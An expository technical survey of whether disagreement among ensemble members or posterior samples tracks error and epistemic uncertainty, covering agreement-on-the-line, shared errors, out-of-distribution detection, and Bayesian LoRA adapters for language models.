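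Kirsch and Gal object that computing the bound requires labels for the unlabeled data, and anyone who has those labels can measure the error directly. The only alternative is to assume that calibration carries over from familiar data. They tested that assumption with 25 wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, ranking the test images by disagreement and measuring calibration as they included images with higher disagreement. Calibration got worse as disagreement rose, even on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, and was worse still on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. They report the same pattern for ImageNet and PACS. The guarantee is therefore weakest on the inputs where a user would most want it. Jiang and colleagues added the circularity to their list of caveats after reading a draft of the criticism.

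The same experiment also supports the regularity that the theory was meant to explain. As Kirsch and Gal included images with more disagreement, the gap between error and disagreement leveled off, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement, apart from a constant offset. Poor calibration need not produce a large gap, because overconfidence on some inputs can offset underconfidence on others. Suppose half of the inputs have 90% of votes for A, which is right 80% of the time, and the other half have 70% of votes for A, which is right 90% of the time. The error rates for the two groups are 0.26 and 0.34, and the disagreement rates are 0.18 and 0.42. Both average 0.30, although neither group is calibrated. Such offsetting can't guarantee a match on a new data set, but it may explain why error and disagreement still match after calibration worsens.

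### Agreement on the line

One way to avoid assuming calibration is to compare many networks at once. On a number of benchmarks, a plot of networks' accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on familiar data gives nearly a straight line, once both axes use the probit scale. This scale replaces a share with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share below it, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.95 becomes 1.64. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, plotted the agreement between pairs of networks in the same way. Wherever accuracy fell on a line, so did agreement, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept:

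$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{rate on new data}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{rate on familiar data}) + b$$

Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a program can fit a and b from unlabeled data and then apply them to each network's accuracy on labeled familiar data. For CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, this line predicts 88.6% accuracy on the new photographs, while the true accuracy line gives 87.9%.

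Baek and colleagues call this method ALine. A refined version, which needs at least three networks, also uses each network's agreement with the others. The table gives its average error in predicting accuracy, in percentage points, next to those of two alternatives. Plain agreement uses the agreement rate as the predicted accuracy. Thresholded confidence finds a confidence cutoff on labeled familiar data and uses the share of new inputs on which a network's confidence exceeds that cutoff as its predicted accuracy.

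| New data | Plain agreement | Refined ALine | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 photographs | 5.98 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| New photographs for ImageNet | 6.70 | 2.06 | 1.14 |
| Satellite images from other times and regions | 8.99 | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| Cell images from other laboratory batches | 8.69 | 0.27 | 2.97 |
| Tissue images from other hospitals | 6.79 | 5.47 | 11.93 |
| Wildlife photographs from other cameras | 7.35 | 4.95 | 12.12 |

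Plain agreement differs from accuracy by 6 to 9 points in every case. The networks had many different designs, and Baek and colleagues note that agreement between such networks may not equal their accuracy. Most of ALine's success comes from using labeled familiar data to correct the agreement rate.

On the tissue and wildlife images, neither accuracy nor agreement follows a clear linear trend. The linear fits for agreement have an R² of only 0.23 and 0.42, compared with at least 0.97 on the six shifts where the method works well. A user can detect a poor fit without labels and distrust the prediction, a check the other methods lack. Baek and colleagues write that ALine beats earlier methods even when the linear fit is poor, although on the wildlife images averaging each network's confidence did slightly better, with an error of 4.46.

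Nobody has a full explanation for the matching lines. Linear models, random forests and other classical methods sometimes show a line for agreement too, but its slope and intercept differ from those of the accuracy line. The networks can also be snapshots saved during a single training run. In one such run on CIFAR-10, the snapshots predicted accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 to within 2.2 points on average.

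*Agreement-on-the-Line* used mostly networks trained from scratch for the task. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extends the method to large pretrained models that are lightly fine-tuned. The accuracies of language models from different developers, fine-tuned to answer questions, fell on one line, and their agreement fell close to it. The image ensemble combined several base models and random starting weights for the last layer. On CIFAR-10.1, ALine's predictions had a relative error of 2%, compared with 17% for plain agreement. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, the errors were 14–15% and 32%, even though the study excluded the corruptions on which agreement correlated poorly.

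### Ranking networks under many kinds of shift

Choosing the best of several networks requires only ranking them correctly. If every network's error were twice its disagreement, disagreement would rank them perfectly despite terrible calibration. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten ways of ranking networks without labels from the new data, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted data sets. The agreement method, which follows Baek and colleagues, had a rank correlation with true accuracy above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 data sets, more than any other method. Yu and colleagues did not measure calibration, but their collection includes CINIC-10 and PACS, on which Kirsch and Gal had found that calibration deteriorated. The agreement method's rank correlation was 0.79 on CINIC-10 and 0.91 on PACS.

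This result is less impressive than it looks, partly because thresholded confidence, which needs only one network, passed 0.7 on 19 data sets. Also, in the simpler version of ALine, any line with a positive slope ranks the networks by their accuracy on familiar data, so disagreement may contribute little to a good ranking. None of the ten methods ranked the networks only by their accuracy on familiar data.

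On tissue images from other hospitals, the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was −0.64, so the networks with higher predicted accuracy tended to do worse. The correlation was −0.53 on chest X-rays of women who were ill, a group that Yu and colleagues chose because networks tend to do badly on it, and 0.16 on blond men in a collection of celebrity faces. Most blond people in the training photographs are women, so networks learn to use sex as a clue to hair color and then confidently label blond men as not blond. Networks that have learned this shortcut agree with one another on the wrong label for these faces. As a check, Yu and colleagues split PACS by type of object, which involves no such shortcut, and the correlations for agreement stayed between 0.68 and 0.92. The face test has only 180 images and 30 models, so its exact correlation is uncertain, but the shortcut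 is a plausible cause of the low value.

### Wrong answers that networks share

When two networks choose different labels, at least one of them is wrong. The average error is therefore never less than half the disagreement, whatever the data or the training method. Agreement offers no matching guarantee that the networks are right. For two labels, the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the exact relation:

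$$P(\text{both wrong}) = \text{average error} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{disagreement}$$

In the example where 90% of votes go to A, two random networks are both wrong 9% of the time if A is right 90% of the time, and 33% of the time if A is right 60% of the time. The error rate rises from 18% to 42%, and the entire increase comes from mistakes that the two networks share.

In 2023, Theisen and colleagues proposed a related measure, the disagreement–error ratio, which divides average disagreement by average error and so requires labelled data. A ratio of 1 means that disagreement equals error, the equality that Jiang and colleagues studied. With two possible labels, it also means that a network shares half of its errors with another network chosen at random. In the example with an error of 0.42, the ratio is 0.43 and 79% of errors are shared. Theisen and colleagues use the ratio to bound how much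 a majority vote can improve on its members, since voting cannot remove a mistake that most members make. *OxEnsemble* (2025) uses it to design ensembles for small data sets.

Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, counted shared mistakes on CIFAR-10. They compared networks trained from different random initializations with networks taken from one region of parameter space by interpolating between two trained networks. Each training run used half of the training images.

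| Design and source of the networks | Both wrong, same label | Both wrong, different labels | Accuracy of averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22-layer ResNet, one region | 19.7% | 4.5% | 72.2% |
| 22-layer ResNet, different starts | 10.5% | 8.1% | 78.2% |
| Fully connected, one region | 24.5% | 16.5% | 52.4% |
| Fully connected, different starts | 18.5% | 20.6% | 53.8% |

When two ResNets from one region are both wrong, they give the same wrong label 81% of the time. The figure is 56% for ResNets from different starts, and would be 11% if wrong labels were random. Different starts therefore help considerably, but a typical pair still gives the same wrong label to about one test image in ten, with no disagreement to reveal the error. Interpolated networks may be more alike than the samples a good Markov chain would draw from one region, so the comparison probably exaggerates how badly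 a local sampler would do.

Shared errors do less harm when the quantity being estimated is a difference. *Wrong Together* (2026) examines programs that simulate how people in various countries would answer survey questions. These are separate simulators, not parameter samples, but the same reasoning applies. If all of them overstate support for some policy by 20 points everywhere, they agree on the wrong level for each country, but the error cancels when one country's estimate is subtracted from another's. Disagreement among the simulators detected errors in levels with an AUROC of 0.72 and errors in differences between countries with an AUROC of 0.88. Using real data from seven countries to estimate each question's bias, then subtracting that bias, cut the average error in the remaining countries from 0.194 to 0.129, while a correction taken from unrelated questions raised it to 0.246.

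### Is the spread itself calibrated?

These tests all check whether disagreement matches the error rate. In *Can We Trust Our Models?*, Hoarau (2026) proposes a test of the spread of the predicted probabilities. The test groups inputs for which the sampled networks give the same set of predictions, and r is the share of inputs in a group that have a positive label. The ensemble is epistemically calibrated if, in every group, the mean squared distance of the individual predictions from r equals their variance.

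Ordinary calibration is a weaker requirement. Suppose that every network predicts 0.7 on half of the inputs, where the true share of positive labels is 0.9. On the other half, where the true share is 0.5, half of the networks predict 0.5 and the rest predict 0.9. The averaged prediction is 0.7 on every input and the overall share of positive labels is also 0.7, so ordinary calibration is perfect. But the mean squared distance between the networks' predictions and the true share is 0.04 on the first half, where the variance of the predictions is 0, and 0.08 on the second half, where the variance is 0.04.

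Hoarau proves that in an epistemically calibrated ensemble, the spread of the networks' predictions gives no information about the label beyond what their average gives. Many users hope that disagreement does give extra information, for example that predictions of 0.7 are wrong more often when the networks disagree. Disagreement would then be a useful warning, but the ensemble would not be epistemically calibrated.

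To measure departures from the ideal, Hoarau sorts inputs into bins by the full set of predictions and averages the difference between squared distance and variance. This requires labeled data, and the number of possible bins can grow exponentially with the number of networks, so in practice a clustering program groups similar sets of predictions. The experiments cover only yes-or-no labels. On simulated data with two bell-shaped clusters, a Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfectly calibrated in this sense. On CIFAR-10, split into ten tasks such as "frog or not", it was among the worst of the Bayesian and ensemble methods because it can only draw straight boundaries. Dropout and a variant that switches off individual weights did well.

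Dropout's good score calls for caution because the size of its spread depends heavily on a dropout rate that an engineer chooses. The predictions' average squared distance from r equals their variance plus (r − p̄)², where p̄ is the average prediction. The variance cancels in the comparison, so the test checks only the ordinary calibration of the average prediction, within finer groups. On a test set full of noisy hidden coins like Young's, exact posterior samples and networks that all answer 0.5 therefore both pass perfectly, even though the variance is 0.16 for the posterior samples and 0 for the identical networks.

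## Tests on unfamiliar inputs and on larger networks

Disagreement can match the error rate over a whole test set and still be low on the one scan that shows a disease absent from the training data. In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue that even exact posterior samples need not disagree on an unfamiliar input, although many researchers expect them to because the samples have to agree where there are data and seem free to differ elsewhere. How much they differ on such an input depends on the prior over functions, which follows from the network's design and the prior on its weights.

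### The prior over functions

If a model contains only two functions, and they differ at every input, a single noise-free example rules one of them out. All posterior samples then agree, even on inputs that look nothing like the example. For samples to disagree on inputs far from the data, the prior must include functions that fit the data equally well but differ on those inputs.

D'Angelo and Henning study this with Gaussian processes, whose posterior can be computed exactly. The variance of the function's value at a new input x is

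$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \sum_i \beta_i(x)\,k(x,x_i)$$

where k is the prior covariance (the kernel), the xᵢ are the training inputs, and the weights βᵢ depend on x and the training inputs. With the popular RBF kernel, the first term is the same everywhere and k(x, xᵢ) shrinks quickly with distance. Uncertainty therefore starts high everywhere and falls only near the data. A periodic kernel, under which every function repeats at a fixed interval, behaves very differently. The table gives the posterior variance after one exact observation at x = 0, for a prior variance of 1 and a period of 6.28.

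| Distance from the observation | RBF prior | Periodic prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 3.14 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 6.28 | 1.00 | 0 |

The two priors give almost the same results near the observation, but one period away the samples agree only under the periodic prior. If the quantity repeats, that agreement is justified even though no training input is nearby. On data with a periodic pattern, D'Angelo and Henning found that the periodic prior reduced the test error from 0.029 to 0.014, but its uncertainty no longer showed where the training data were. They conclude that good generalization and high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs can conflict. The periodic prior would be useless for rejecting everything unlike the training data, but better for deciding which predictions to trust.

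Ordinary networks don't have an RBF prior. With ReLU units, the prior variance depends on the input, and the kernel does not behave like a measure of distance. In a ReLU network without bias terms, halving every pixel value halves every raw output and therefore their spread across samples, so a photograph darkened almost to black would produce almost no disagreement. On a simple two-cluster data set, D'Angelo and Henning found that the exact uncertainty of an infinitely wide ReLU network was a poor guide to where the data lay. HMC samples from networks of moderate width gave similar results, so poor sampling was not the cause.

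They also computed the exact posterior for pairs of handwritten digits, with 1,000 training images per pair. The most uncertain test digit had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain picture of clothing. This shows that the two groups overlap, but not that digits are often rated more uncertain than clothing.

A designer can change the prior over functions by changing the network's units or the prior on its weights. Networks with cosine units come close to the RBF behavior, at least for inputs with few dimensions. In one test, two weight priors for the same network both fit the data well but gave vastly different uncertainty away from the data. Methods that impose a chosen prior over functions require the designer to specify the regions where it should hold, and nobody can list every kind of unfamiliar input in advance.

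*Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021) points out that Bayesian networks have often been only marginally better at detecting unfamiliar inputs than networks with no measure of epistemic uncertainty. The HMC image classifier fits that pattern, with only a slight advantage over a deep ensemble on unfamiliar photographs.

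### Inputs that are far away and inputs that are merely different

An input can be unfamiliar because its values are extreme or because it combines ordinary values in a new way. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues separate these two cases in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They trained models on chemical measurements of white wines and used each model's epistemic uncertainty to pick out red wines. They then repeated the test with red and white wines matched for distance from the training data. The table gives the AUROC.

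| Score | All wines | Wines matched for distance |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Ensemble trained on resampled data | 0.960 | 0.639 |
| Gaussian process | 0.979 | 0.566 |
| Dropout | 0.937 | 0.528 |
| SWAG | 0.910 | 0.488 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.933 | 0.424 |
| Distance from the training data alone | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Classifier trained on both kinds of wine | 0.997 | 0.954 |

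On the full set, a simple distance calculation beat every model, so a high AUROC there is weak evidence that disagreement detects unfamiliar inputs. On the matched wines, the two ensembles did best because their members disagreed more on red wine. But an AUROC of 0.67 is low, given that a trained classifier could tell the wines apart with an AUROC of 0.95.

Wizgall and colleagues also checked the uncertainty estimates directly, on regression tasks where they knew the right posterior. The two methods that did best on those tasks, both built on Gaussian processes, scored only 0.55 and 0.53 on the matched wines. A method that estimates missing information well can therefore still be bad at detecting unfamiliar inputs. They cite two theoretical arguments for this. Li and colleagues argued in 2025 that a classifier's uncertainty about labels does not in general determine whether an input is out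 of distribution. In 2026 Paplhám and colleagues showed that ranking inputs by epistemic uncertainty is generally not the best strategy for detecting those that are out of distribution.

### Disagreement between raw scores

Some of the trouble may come from the measure rather than the samples. The softmax, the final step that turns a classifier's raw scores into probabilities, can give nearly the same probabilities for very different scores. Suppose one sample gives "cat" and "dog" raw scores of 10 and 0, and another gives them 20 and 0. Both put the probability of "cat" above 0.9999, so the mutual information is practically zero.

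Raina (2025), in *Logit Disagreement*, compares the raw scores directly. For each of M parameter samples, the method takes the raw score z_s of the label that the averaged prediction favors and replaces any negative score with a tiny positive number. It then computes

$$D = \frac{\big(\sum_s z_s\big)^2}{\sum_s z_s^2}$$

which is M if all the scores are equal and falls toward 1 if one of them dominates. The cat example gives 1.8 out of a possible 2. Raina drew 500 samples from mean-field variational networks trained on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. The table compares the AUROC of D, with low values counted as unfamiliar, with those of mutual information and the entropy of the averaged prediction.

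| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Mutual information | Raw-score disagreement | Entropy of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Clothing | 0.958 | 0.981 | 0.988 |
| Digits | Characters from 50 alphabets | 0.960 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| Digits | Japanese characters | 0.973 | 0.978 | 0.973 |
| Digits | Letters A to I | 0.954 | 0.959 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.967 |
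| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.898 | 0.898 | 0.903 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes | 0.937 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 0.939 | 0.950 | 0.949 |

Raw-score disagreement beat mutual information on seven of the eight tests and tied on the other. It beat plain entropy, which does not isolate disagreement, on four tests and did worse on the other four. The gains look larger at a fixed threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, where mutual information missed 34% of the house numbers, entropy 22% and raw-score disagreement 16%.

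It is not clear that disagreement produced these gains. The formula is the same as

$$D = \frac{M}{1 + \mathrm{Var}(z_s)/\bar z^{\,2}}$$

so D falls when the samples spread out, but also when the average raw score z̄ is low. With a standard deviation of 2 and 500 samples, an average score of 10 gives 481 and an average of 4 gives 400. A low top score is already a well-known warning sign in a single network, and Raina's tables don't include it as a baseline. Adding the same number to all of a sample's raw scores also changes D, though it leaves the probabilities exactly as they were. And for the CIFAR-10 network, Raina multiplied the standard deviations in the final layer by 100 at prediction time to get more variation, so those samples did not come from the distribution that training had fitted.

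Results on larger images also count against mutual information as a detector. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested 18 methods on ImageNet, using a common 50-layer network, for how well they tell clean photographs from mildly corrupted ones. The best score computed from sampled predictions was often one that doesn't measure disagreement. Switching the most successful sampling method, a network with several output layers, to mutual information lowered its AUROC to that of one ordinary network.

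### Groups of networks that come to agree

Disagreement can also vanish simply because of averaging. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch takes S groups of M networks and treats each group's averaged prediction as if it came from a single model. Write p_ij for the prediction of network j in group i, p̄_i for the average within that group, and p̄ for the average over all the networks. The chain rule for mutual information splits the total disagreement in two:

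$$I_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{S}\sum_i H(\bar p_i)}_{\text{between groups}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\sum_i\Big[H(\bar p_i) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_j H(p_{ij})\Big]}_{\text{within groups}}$$

The entropies of the group averages cancel when the two parts are added, so nothing is lost from the total. As M grows, every p̄_i approaches the same average over all possible trained networks, so the first part goes to zero and the second approaches the mutual information of the whole population of networks.

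For example, if half of all networks give rain a probability of 0.99 and the other half give it 0.01, the total disagreement is 0.637 nats. With many groups, the disagreement between groups is about 0.32 nats for groups of two, 0.14 for groups of four and 0.04 for groups of twelve. The rest is disagreement within groups, which someone who sees only the group averages cannot measure.

Kirsch divided 24 small residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, from 24 single networks to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, mutual information on photographs of house numbers concentrated near zero, and the AUROC for detecting those photographs slowly declined. Some of the decline in mutual information occurred because the number of groups fell from 24 to 2, and using few samples lowers the estimate. A small regression experiment with four training points avoided this problem by always using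 ten groups, and disagreement between them still shrank steadily as their size rose from 1 to 64 networks. Groups of random forests showed the same effect.

The group averages are nearly the same, so low disagreement between them correctly shows that it hardly matters which group an engineer deploys. But this agreement doesn't establish that the data have settled the answer.

### Wider networks

Kirsch suspects that something similar happens inside a single wide network. Each layer adds up the contributions of many units, and if the units act like separate small models, a wide network is already an ensemble. An ensemble of such networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, and its members would agree too much.

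To support this, Kirsch cites the theory of infinitely wide networks, saying that it implies all random starts lead to the same function. That holds only if the networks' outputs before training are negligible. Otherwise, differences between the random starting functions persist after training at inputs far from the data. Kirsch calls the connection speculative.

The measurements are better supported. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits, making the two hidden layers up to 128 times wider, and used pictures of clothing as unfamiliar inputs. The "gap" in the table is the average mutual information on clothing minus the average on digits.

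| Width | Gap in mutual information | AUROC, mutual information | AUROC, entropy of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.188 | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| ×2 | 0.194 | 0.835 | 0.841 |
| ×4 | 0.169 | 0.840 | 0.845 |
| ×8 | 0.144 | 0.842 | 0.847 |
| ×32 | 0.099 | 0.847 | 0.851 |
| ×64 | 0.104 | 0.848 | 0.851 |
| ×128 | 0.100 | 0.848 | 0.851 |

Mutual information fell on every kind of image as the networks widened, and the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images nearly halved, but ranking images by it worked slightly better. The word "collapse" therefore applies here only to the level of disagreement. However, a cutoff chosen for the narrow networks would let through many more clothing images if applied to the wide ones.

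If a wide network contains an ensemble, it should be possible to extract it. Kirsch trained ten masks on one digit network of width 64. Each mask keeps some rows and columns of every weight matrix and removes the others. The training rewarded masks that differed from one another and still classified the digits well. The ten resulting sub-networks had almost as much mutual information as ten separately trained networks of the same width. However, the amount of disagreement depends partly on how strongly the training rewards diversity. The entropy of the sub-networks' averaged prediction was also worse at detecting clothing than the entropy of the intact network's prediction.

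A second method needs no training. Many image classifiers compute features for each region of a photograph and average them before the final prediction. Kirsch removed the averaging so that each region gave its own prediction, then measured the disagreement among up to 49 regions in networks from the ResNet family. When the program rejected the most uncertain photographs first, this disagreement predicted accuracy better than the entropy of the original network's predictions, although calibration was worse. Rescaling the raw scores removed much of the advantage. All the regions share the same weights, so their disagreement may also be largely unrelated to uncertainty about parameters. A patch of sky and the bird in front of it can suggest different labels even if the right parameters are known.

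Kirsch describes the results as mixed but promising, and accepts that they do not prove that wide networks are hidden ensembles.

### Small training sets

Fellaji and Pennerath, who first reported that disagreement declines with network size, also found low disagreement when training data were scarce and ignorance should have been greatest. They trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks on increasingly large subsets of CIFAR-10. Above about 1,000 images, mutual information fell as data were added, as expected. Below that, it rose as data were added and was about as high on test images the ensembles classified correctly as on those they misclassified, so it did not help identify errors.

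The failure also affects the ranking of unfamiliar inputs. Fellaji and Pennerath trained fully connected networks of many sizes on CIFAR-10 and used mutual information to detect images of house numbers. Detection worked well for large networks trained on plenty of data. For large networks trained on little data, the AUROC was below 0.5, meaning that the networks tended to disagree less about house numbers than about new CIFAR-10 images. The same reversal appeared for small networks trained on a lot of data, and Fellaji and Pennerath could not explain it. On handwritten digits, disagreement was higher for the unfamiliar images at every network size they tried. The outcome therefore depends on the data set, and Kirsch's reassuring table is based on handwritten digits, the easier of the two.

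Fellaji and Pennerath expected networks with more parameters to disagree more, since a larger model can fit the data in more ways. No theorem guarantees this, and larger networks may have less left to learn. Disagreement also rose as data was added, which Wimmer and colleagues had seen too, and this is harder to justify. With so few images, all ten networks probably made similar, vague predictions. Young's theorem describes another way networks can agree misleadingly, which is through training on many data sets.

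### Separating disagreement from noise

Mutual information and average entropy are meant to measure different things, so an ambiguous image and an unfamiliar one should get different pairs of values. On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues found that the two measures tended to rise and fall together, with a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods that produce a distribution of predictions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.91 for a mean-field Bayesian network that predicts fire danger.

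Much of this may come from the softmax. For a yes-or-no label with probability p, a small standard deviation s in the raw score produces a standard deviation of about s·p(1 − p) in the probability. Putting this into the earlier approximation for mutual information gives

$$I \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,s^2\,p(1-p)$$

Entropy also peaks at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1. If the raw scores had the same spread on every input, entropy and mutual information would therefore rank all inputs identically, even though the spread had nothing to do with noise. With s = 0.5, mutual information is about 0.031 at p = 0.5 and 0.0012 at p = 0.99. The second value is rightly lower, because uncertainty about the raw score matters less when the outcome is nearly certain. A high correlation between the two measures therefore can't prove on its own that the estimates are wrong.

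The true quantities can also be correlated. ImageNet has fewer training examples of ambiguous images, so networks should know less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues put this unavoidable correlation at 0.45 or less, well below what they measured. Wizgall and colleagues could compute it exactly on their regression tasks, where the true noise and the true posterior variance had an average rank correlation of 0.42. The average correlation between the estimates was 0.36 for deep ensembles, 0.50 for dropout and 0.57 for SWAG. Compared task by task, the ensembles' correlation was slightly lower than the true one, and dropout's was 0.08 too high. The problem therefore looks much milder on these tasks than on ImageNet, possibly because regression has no softmax to make the two estimates correlate.

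Low correlation between the epistemic and aleatoric estimates is weak evidence that either is accurate, since unrelated random numbers would also be uncorrelated. In the wine study's regression tasks, the methods with the least correlated estimates did not give the most accurate ones. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains one part of a network to predict reducible error and another to predict ambiguity in the labels. On five benchmarks, this greatly reduced the correlation without hurting the predictions, and the ambiguity estimates tracked disagreement among annotators. However, the epistemic estimate in this approach is a learned prediction of error rather than a comparison of parameter samples.

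Mucsányi and colleagues likewise suggest combining two specialized scores, a distance-based detector and the entropy of an ordinary network, which had a rank correlation of only 0.15. The detector was the best at finding photographs corrupted at the strength it had been tuned on, but it lost its lead on stronger corruptions. They also warn against relying on small benchmarks, because on nine of their thirteen tasks the rankings of methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation of 0.5 or less.

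### Disagreement among people

When several people label the same image, the spread of their answers is a measure of its ambiguity that is independent of the networks. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, compared this spread with the answers of eight networks of three designs, all pretrained and then fine-tuned on one label per image. These networks are not posterior samples, but people use their agreement in the same way. On 50.4% of CIFAR-10 test images, each labelled by 51 people, the networks all gave the same answer while the people disagreed. On photographs of facial expressions with up to ten labels each, the figure was 33.5%.

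Singh and Pakrashi call these critical failures, because an automatic system would accept images that a person might want to refer to an expert. The CIFAR-10 figure exaggerates the problem, because it counts an image as contested if even one of 51 people dissents. If every voter, human or network, independently gave a stray answer 2% of the time, the 51 people would all agree on 36% of images and the eight networks on 85%. The observed figures are 35.7% and 83.5%, so the difference in the number of voters could account for nearly all of the gap. A majority of the networks chose the wrong label on only eight of the 5,044 images in question. The facial expressions are stronger evidence, because the two groups of voters are closer in size and a majority of the networks chose the wrong label on 103 of the 1,195 images.

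If people disagree about a blurred face because the image is ambiguous, the uncertainty is aleatoric, and a good measure of epistemic uncertainty should ignore it. On the facial expressions, the networks' average entropy had a rank correlation of 0.57 with human disagreement, and the entropy of their votes had 0.42. The theory predicts this order, although 0.57 is still a modest correlation for a measure of ambiguity. The images that bear most directly on epistemic uncertainty are those that people label unanimously and the networks do not, which made up 2.6% of the CIFAR-10 images and 5.2% of the faces. Singh and Pakrashi treat these mainly as a waste of reviewers' time, but they are the images that a network could still learn to label as people do.

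## Experiments with language models and reward models

An 8-billion-parameter language model takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so ten complete parameter samples would take up about 160 gigabytes. Storing them is manageable, but producing them is much harder because the posterior over all the parameters depends on the trillions of words in the training text, which a sampler would have to go through repeatedly. Sommer and Rügamer expect sampling to spread to larger models, but write that current uses typically involve only millions of parameters. Researchers therefore usually keep the pretrained model fixed and sample the parameters of a small addition trained on a particular task.

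### Sampling an adapter

The usual addition is a LoRA adapter, short for "low-rank adaptation". If W₀ is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted model uses

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where B has r columns and A has r rows. The rank r is small, often 8. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together contain 65,536. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, attached rank-8 adapters to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. The adapters had about 4.5 million weights in total, or 0.06% of the model, so ten samples of them would take up only about 90 megabytes.

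Every sample uses the same base model. The methods differ in which parts of the adapter vary and in what determines how much they vary.

| Method | What varies between samples | What determines the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace-LoRA | The adapter's weights | A bell curve fitted around one trained adapter |
| BLoB | A, while B stays fixed | A bell curve learned during training |
| Training-free Bayesianization | Noise around a finished adapter | A search for a suitable noise level |
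| Independently trained adapters | The whole adapter | Differences between training runs |
| Rank masks | Which of the r components are switched on | Probabilities learned during training |
| BaLoRA | A, while B stays fixed | The size of each weight and the current input |

Rank masks are Zhang and colleagues' own method. The product BA is a sum of r simple matrices, and each sample randomly includes or omits each one. The method adds only 520 trained numbers to the 4.5 million.

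Coscia, Löwe and Welling (2026), in *BaLoRA*, multiply every weight in A by random noise:

$$A_{ij} = \theta_{ij}\,\big(1 + \sqrt{\alpha(x)}\;\varepsilon_{ij}\big)$$

Here θ_ij is the trained value, ε_ij is standard normal noise, and a small network computes α from the input x. The distribution over weights therefore changes from one question to the next. A standard posterior depends only on the prior and the training data, so these samples are only loosely Bayesian.

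### What adapter samples have in common

With any of these methods, the samples approximate a posterior over adapters, given the fine-tuning data and the base model. Their disagreement reflects the uncertainty about the adapter that remains after fine-tuning, but not uncertainty about the base model's own weights. If the base model learned a wrong date for an obscure battle, science questions used to train the adapters give no evidence about that date, and the adapters may all repeat it. Some might change the date, but only as a side effect of their training. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, acknowledge that such errors can remain even when every adapter agrees.

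Some methods restrict the samples further. When B is fixed at rank 8, the outputs of an adapted matrix can differ in only 8 of 4,096 directions. With rank masks, an input that the trained A maps to zero produces no spread at that matrix, however unfamiliar the input is.

Using different base models helps only partly. The six simulators of survey answers in *Wrong Together* came from four model families, but 58% of the variance of their errors was common to all six. Disagreement among the simulators could not reveal that shared part. Adapters on a single base model probably share more of their error variance.

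### Better calibration from averaging

Zhang and colleagues trained adapters on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, then tested them on new questions of the same kind and on college chemistry and physics questions. BLoB, training-free Bayesianization and rank masks each used ten samples. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error in percent.

| Method | Accuracy, same kind | Calibration error, same kind | Accuracy, chemistry | Calibration error, chemistry | Calibration error, physics |
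|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary adapter | 87.9 | 9.8 | 45.8 | 32.5 | 38.4 |
| Independently trained adapters | 87.4 | 8.2 | 49.7 | 18.9 | 26.8 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 87.9 | 8.9 | 48.3 | 14.5 | 13.2 |
| BLoB | 87.7 | 3.4 | 43.8 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| Training-free Bayesianization | 88.2 | 4.5 | 42.7 | 15.3 | 16.3 |
| Rank masks | 88.2 | 3.1 | 50.0 | 14.6 | 15.5 |
| SoRA, no sampling | 86.8 | 8.7 | 50.4 | 13.9 | 16.2 |

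All the sampling methods were better calibrated than the ordinary adapter, and the difference was largest on the college questions. In chemistry, the ordinary adapter's average log loss was 1.91, compared with 1.25 for rank masks. Giving each of the four options a probability of 25% would score 1.39, so the ordinary adapter's overconfidence made it worse than guessing by that measure.

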